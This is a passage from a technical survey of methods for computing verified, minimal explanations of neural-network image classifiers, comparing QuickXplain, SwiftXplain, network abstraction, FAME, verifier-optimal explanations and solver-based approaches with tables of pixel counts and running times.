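| GTSRB, convolutional | 569.0 | 1,897.6 | 355.8 | 251.0 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 | 438.0 | 465.8 | 238.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 | 1,617.0 | 553.5 | 371.1 |

The explanations for the three images shown in the paper shrink by more than these averages. For an MNIST "2", the explanation shrinks from 187 to 137 pixels and the computation time falls from 635 to 51 seconds. For a traffic sign, the figures are 276 to 117 pixels and 703 to 49 seconds, and for a photograph, 208 to 146 pixels and 482 to 57 seconds. The MNIST explanations shrank by only 4 to 5 per cent on average, so the gain on that dataset is almost entirely in speed.

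With the new order, QuickXplain removed less than one more pixel on average and took 13 to 33 per cent longer. Both kinds of batching help most when few features are necessary. In a separate comparison on the MNIST convolutional network, explanations of 82 pixels took 211 checks, compared with 784 for the one-by-one procedure. On the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, explanations of 489 pixels took 985 checks, compared with 1,024.

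The gains extend to two transformer networks. For the aircraft-taxiing task, explanations fell from 150 to 91 pixels and the time from 749 to 378 seconds. For film reviews of more than 500 tokens, explanations fell from 20 to 15 tokens and the time from 161 to 37 seconds. The review figures leave out every explanation of 50 tokens or more, so typical explanations are probably longer than reported.

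Explanation size varied with both the training method and the type of image. A digit classifier trained on adversarial examples needed 128 pixels on average to explain correct decisions, against 177 for the same architecture with ordinary training. Adversarial training also raised the share of correctly classified images with an empty explanation from 4 to 52 per cent. The digit classifier's explanations tended to be larger for cropped photographs and traffic signs than for digits. Size separated photographs from digits with an AUROC (the chance that a random photograph has a larger explanation than a random digit) of 93 per cent, and traffic signs from digits with an AUROC of 98 per cent. The classifier's confidence did worse on both, though it requires one run of the network rather than many queries.

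### Running queries in parallel

Izza and colleagues address the same bottleneck by using more processors. Suppose 12 features are in a fixed order and four processors are available. The program SwiftXplain tests in parallel whether it is enough to fix the first 3, 6, 9 or 12 features. If fixing the first 6 is not enough but fixing the first 9 is, features 10 to 12 can be freed, and one of features 7, 8 and 9 must stay fixed. A second round of tests finds which one. If the first 7 are too few and the first 8 are enough, feature 8 stays fixed, feature 9 is freed, and the search continues among features 1 to 7.

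Towards the end, when most of the remaining features are probably necessary, SwiftXplain switches to testing several features in parallel, freeing a different one on each processor. If every query finds a counterexample, all these features stay fixed in a single step. If several queries find none, SwiftXplain frees only one of the features, because freeing two together can change the class even when freeing either one alone cannot. This happens with features 1 and 2 in the three-feature classifier at ε = 0.45.

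On a fully connected GTSRB network, SwiftXplain took 12.2 seconds per image, compared with 63.1 for the deletion procedure with the same verifier. SwiftXplain had 60 processor cores and the deletion procedure had two, so SwiftXplain reserved almost six times as much processor time despite finishing sooner. On one MNIST network, the gain was only 9 per cent. On two convolutional networks, the deletion procedure exceeded its four-hour limit for all 25 test images, while SwiftXplain finished them all, averaging 74 minutes per image for GTSRB and 86 minutes for MNIST.

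### Explaining a smaller network first

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation each query needs, without changing the order of queries. Their method merges neurons that behave similarly, which gives a much smaller abstract network. For each score, the abstract network returns a range that always contains the original network's score. A proof about the abstract network therefore also holds for the original.

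In their example, merging all three hidden neurons gives one neuron whose range covers the ranges of all three. With feature 1 free, that range is 3 to 7, so s₁ lies between 12 and 28 and s₂ between 31 and 59. The abstract network is therefore enough to prove that feature 1 can be left free. With features 1 and 2 free, the range widens to 1 to 7. Then s₁ can reach 28 and s₂ can fall to 17, so the proof fails.

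When this happens, the method looks for a counterexample in the abstract network and runs it through the original. If the original network also changes class, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise the abstraction was too coarse, and the method splits some of the merged neurons. In this example, separating the third neuron from the other two restores the original ranges of 8 to 22 and 37 to 55.

This reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 on CIFAR-10 and from 23,504 to 10,235 on GTSRB. Most features needed only a coarse abstraction. The explanation also shrank faster, which is useful if someone stops the run early. After 100 seconds on MNIST, the average explanation had 204 pixels, compared with 409 for queries on the original network.

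In the same experiments, Anchors, which does not guarantee sufficiency, took 0.56 seconds per MNIST image and was over 200 times faster than the abstraction method. However, only 25 per cent of its explanations were sufficient within the ball on MNIST, and only 3 per cent on CIFAR-10.

### FAME and the budget for a change of class

Binary search, QuickXplain and SwiftXplain all depend on a good feature order, which requires some idea of which features matter, the very thing an explanation is meant to show. *FAME* avoids this circularity by considering all the features together. It computes bounds that are linear in the inputs and uses them to find the most each free feature could contribute to a change of class. These contributions add up, so a set of features can be freed together if its total stays within a budget.

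For the three-feature classifier, the budget is 2, the value of s at v. At ε = 0.45, freeing features 1, 2 and 3 uses 1.8, 0.45 and 0.45 of the budget, respectively. Freeing features 2 and 3 together uses 0.9, and freeing feature 1 as well would exceed the budget, so the method leaves {1} fixed without being given a feature order.

With one rival class, starting with the features that use the least of the budget frees as many as possible. With several rivals, each has its own budget, and choosing the largest set of features that fits within all of them becomes NP-hard. FAME then uses a greedy rule, which works out what share of each budget a feature would use and picks the feature whose largest share is smallest. If the budgets are 10 and 20, a feature that uses 2 and 8 has a largest share of 40 per cent, while one that uses 3 and 3 has a largest share of 30 per cent and goes first.

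In a real network the linear bounds are approximate, and they loosen as more features vary. FAME therefore first computes them assuming that at most k features vary at once, and frees a batch of at most k features. It then recomputes the bounds with that batch free and at most k others varying, and repeats this until it can free no more. Finally, it tests the remaining features one at a time. The result is a weak AXp from which no single feature can be removed using these bounds. An exact verifier can then try to shrink it to an AXp.

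The next table uses the same radii as the VeriX+ experiments. Its last columns show FAME followed by VeriX+.

| Network | VeriX+: pixels | Seconds | FAME: pixels | Seconds | Both: pixels | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.2 | 13.9 | 225.1 | 8.8 | 224.4 | 13.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.8 | 56.7 | 122.1 | 5.6 | 113.5 | 33.8 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.4 | 56.2 | 332.7 | 5.3 | 332.7 | 9.3 |
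| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.3 | 185.0 | 322.4 | 7.4 | 322.4 | 138.1 |

FAME was faster on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on the last. Its explanations were larger on the fully connected GTSRB network, although the FAME paper describes them as consistently smaller. Its size advantage on MNIST is also uncertain, because the VeriX+ paper reports 179.5 pixels for its own method on the fully connected network, well below both 280 and FAME's 225. The two papers may have used different images.

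The exact stage removed fewer than nine pixels on average. On the convolutional GTSRB network, it removed none and added more than two minutes to the running time. The explanations FAME found with its fast bounds were therefore already close to minimal on these small networks.

On ResNet-2B, a deeper network for CIFAR-10, VeriX+ ran out of time or memory, but FAME finished. A single round freed 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, and repeated rounds with tighter bounds raised the average to 476, in about 32 minutes on a data-centre GPU. The reported average for the full pipeline, which adds the last pass, is only 241 free pixels. Extra tests cannot reduce the number of free pixels, so the two averages probably cover different images. The explanation fixes about half of the picture if 476 pixels are free and about three quarters if 241 are.

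### What a timeout does to minimality

Queries on large networks need a time limit, and a verifier that reaches the limit returns "unknown". The deletion procedure must then keep the feature fixed, as it did for feature 3 of the small network with the interval verifier. The result is still sufficient, because the procedure frees a feature only after a proof. But showing that it is minimal requires a counterexample for every fixed feature, which an "unknown" does not provide. The result is therefore a weak AXp but may not be an AXp.

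De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, explained decisions of a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per query. For MNIST images at ε = 0.25, the deletion approach kept 452 of the 784 pixels fixed after about four hours per image. It found no counterexamples and kept each of those pixels fixed only because the query timed out.

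### Verifier-optimal explanations

De Palma and colleagues propose a definition that records what the verifier could establish. It sorts the features into three sets:

- the invariants I, which the verifier proved can vary together without changing the class;
- the counterfactuals C, for which it found a counterexample;
- the unknowns U, for which it reached no conclusion.

The explanation consists of the features in C and U, and the sets must meet three conditions. First, the verifier proves that the class is safe when the features in I are free, but cannot prove this when any one further feature is also free. Second, if U is not empty, the verifier returns "unknown" when the features in I and U are free. Third, for every feature in C, the verifier finds a counterexample when that feature is free along with those in I and U. With a complete verifier, U is empty and the explanation is an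 ordinary distance-restricted AXp.

The algorithm computes the sets with the deletion procedure, except that after a timeout it leaves the unresolved feature free in later queries instead of fixing it. The paper compares this version with the original on a small breast-cancer classifier with nine features at ε = 0.6, testing the features in numerical order.

| Feature tested | Standard: free features | Outcome | Verifier-optimal: free features | Outcome |
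|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, in turn | 1, up to 1–5 | Proved | 1, up to 1–5 | Proved |
| 6 | 1–6 | Counterexample | 1–6 | Counterexample |
| 7 | 1–5, 7 | Timeout | 1–5, 7 | Timeout |
| 8 | 1–5, 8 | Proved | 1–5, 7, 8 | Counterexample |
| 9 | 1–5, 8, 9 | Timeout | 1–5, 7, 9 | Counterexample |

The standard explanation is {6, 7, 9}. The other procedure returns {6, 7, 8, 9}, with 7 as the only unknown. This explanation is larger because feature 7 is free when the algorithm tests feature 8, so the verifier has a larger region to check. After the first unknown, the verifier is unlikely to complete another proof, because each later region contains one it has already failed to prove safe.

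This outcome breaks the paper's definition. In the standard run, the verifier proved that features 1 to 5 and 8 can vary together, so {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} fails the first condition. The paper includes a theorem that the algorithm always meets all three conditions, but the theorem's proof overlooks that the verifier can fail to find a proof with the unknowns free and still find one with the unknowns fixed.

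The table contains enough information to repair the example. Let the invariants be 1 to 5 and 8, the counterfactuals 6 and 7, and the only unknown 9. These sets meet all three conditions, provided the verifier finds the known counterexamples again in slightly larger regions. The explanation is then {6, 7, 9}, the same as the standard one, but with the added information that only feature 9 might be superfluous, because freeing either 6 or 7 allows a counterexample.

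The definition also assumes that the verifier always gives the same answer to the same query. This assumption can fail if the verifier has a time limit, because the answer then depends on the computer, or if it reuses work from earlier queries, because the answer then depends on what the program did before.

De Palma and colleagues regard counterfactuals as more important to the decision than unknowns, but the counterexample for a feature may not depend on that feature. This can happen if varying the invariants and unknowns alone could already change the class and the verifier did not detect it. To test for this, one can reset the feature in the counterexample to its observed value and run the network once. If the original class returns, the feature was needed for that counterexample.

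### Results on networks with up to 230,000 ReLUs

Leaving the unknowns free makes counterexamples much easier to find, because the search region is larger. The table gives averages over ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one.

| ReLUs, dataset and ε | Standard: fixed pixels | Seconds | Counterfactuals | Unknowns | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600, MNIST, 0.25 | 247.8 | 2,690 | 160.3 | 94.4 | 613 |
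| 24,600, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 461.0 | 8,984 | 210.4 | 251.7 | 1,151 |
| 230,000, MNIST, 0.25 | 452.0 | 14,318 | 207.3 | 249.3 | 4,447 |
| 230,000, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 730.7 | 25,487 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 6,533 |

The standard procedure found no counterexample in any row. The verifier-optimal explanations were at most 3 per cent larger and took at most a third of the time, because a query that finds a counterexample ends before its time limit. The difference in size is small, probably because the algorithm first tests the pixels that look least important and so frees most of them before the first timeout.

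Both columns of times come from FaVeX, the paper's algorithm, which adds three techniques to the basic procedure. It first tests features in batches, giving each batch query a tenth of the time limit, and switches permanently to testing one feature at a time once it fails to free a single feature. It starts each query from the case splits saved from the previous one. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the input that came closest to being one in the previous query, varying only the newly freed feature.

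On a GTSRB network with 100 ReLUs, these techniques cut the time for a standard explanation to 30 seconds, compared with 688 for the one-by-one procedure and 477 for binary search. The gains shrink on large networks. On the CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 ReLUs, FaVeX took 6,533 seconds, compared with 6,869 for the one-by-one procedure and 8,284 for binary search. Binary search was the slowest because most batches contained a pixel that the verifier could not free. Reusing case splits did not help on this network either.

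The search method also affects which set a pixel belongs to. On the large MNIST network, the one-by-one procedure found 142 counterfactuals and FaVeX found 207, although their explanations had almost the same total size. A pixel may therefore be unknown because the search was not thorough enough.

### Unrestricted explanations from a solver

Without a radius, every free feature can take any value in its full range, so the bounds start out wide. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, compute explanations without a radius using an exact solver. They encode the network as linear constraints, with one binary variable per ReLU for whether the neuron is on. Before each solver call, they check whether interval arithmetic alone can answer the question. If it can't, they still use its bounds to simplify the constraints.

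In their example, x₁ ranges from 0 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.5, and v = (0.7, 0.2). One hidden neuron computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0). Over the full ranges, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the solver needs a variable for this neuron. If x₁ is fixed at 0.7, the difference lies between 0.2 and 0.5, so the neuron is always on and the solver no longer needs the variable. The predicted class then scores at least 1.1 and the other class at most 1.0, so feature 2 can be left free without a solver call.

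The method returns the same explanations as the original solver-based procedure of Ignatiev and colleagues. For 180 digit images with 64 pixels each, on a network with six layers of 12 neurons, it reduced the total time from 3,505 to 376 seconds. For 20 MNIST images, on a network with six layers of eight neurons, it reduced the time from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds. It was slower on several smaller networks. In the MNIST run, the solver took only 0.13 seconds. The rest of the time went to the bound computations and other surrounding steps, which the paper describes as minimal overhead.

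The following figures come from different networks, radii and computers, so they do not rank the methods.

| Source | Network | Range of free pixels | Time per image | Hardware | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomes and colleagues | Six layers of eight neurons, MNIST | Full | 126 s | Laptop | Proved |
| Izza and colleagues | Convolutional, GTSRB | Within ε | 4,449 s | 60 processor cores | Proved |
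| *FAME* | ResNet-2B, CIFAR-10 | Within 2/255 | 1,935 s | Data-centre GPU | Not proved |
| De Palma and colleagues | 230,000 ReLUs, MNIST | Within 0.25 | 4,447 s | GPU and six processor cores | Not proved |

The first and last rows both concern MNIST digits, but the last network has thousands of times as many neurons. Its training also made it robust to changes of up to 0.2, which makes proofs easier to find. The solver in the first row had to allow every free pixel to change from black to white, so its explanations hold for all inputs in 𝔽.
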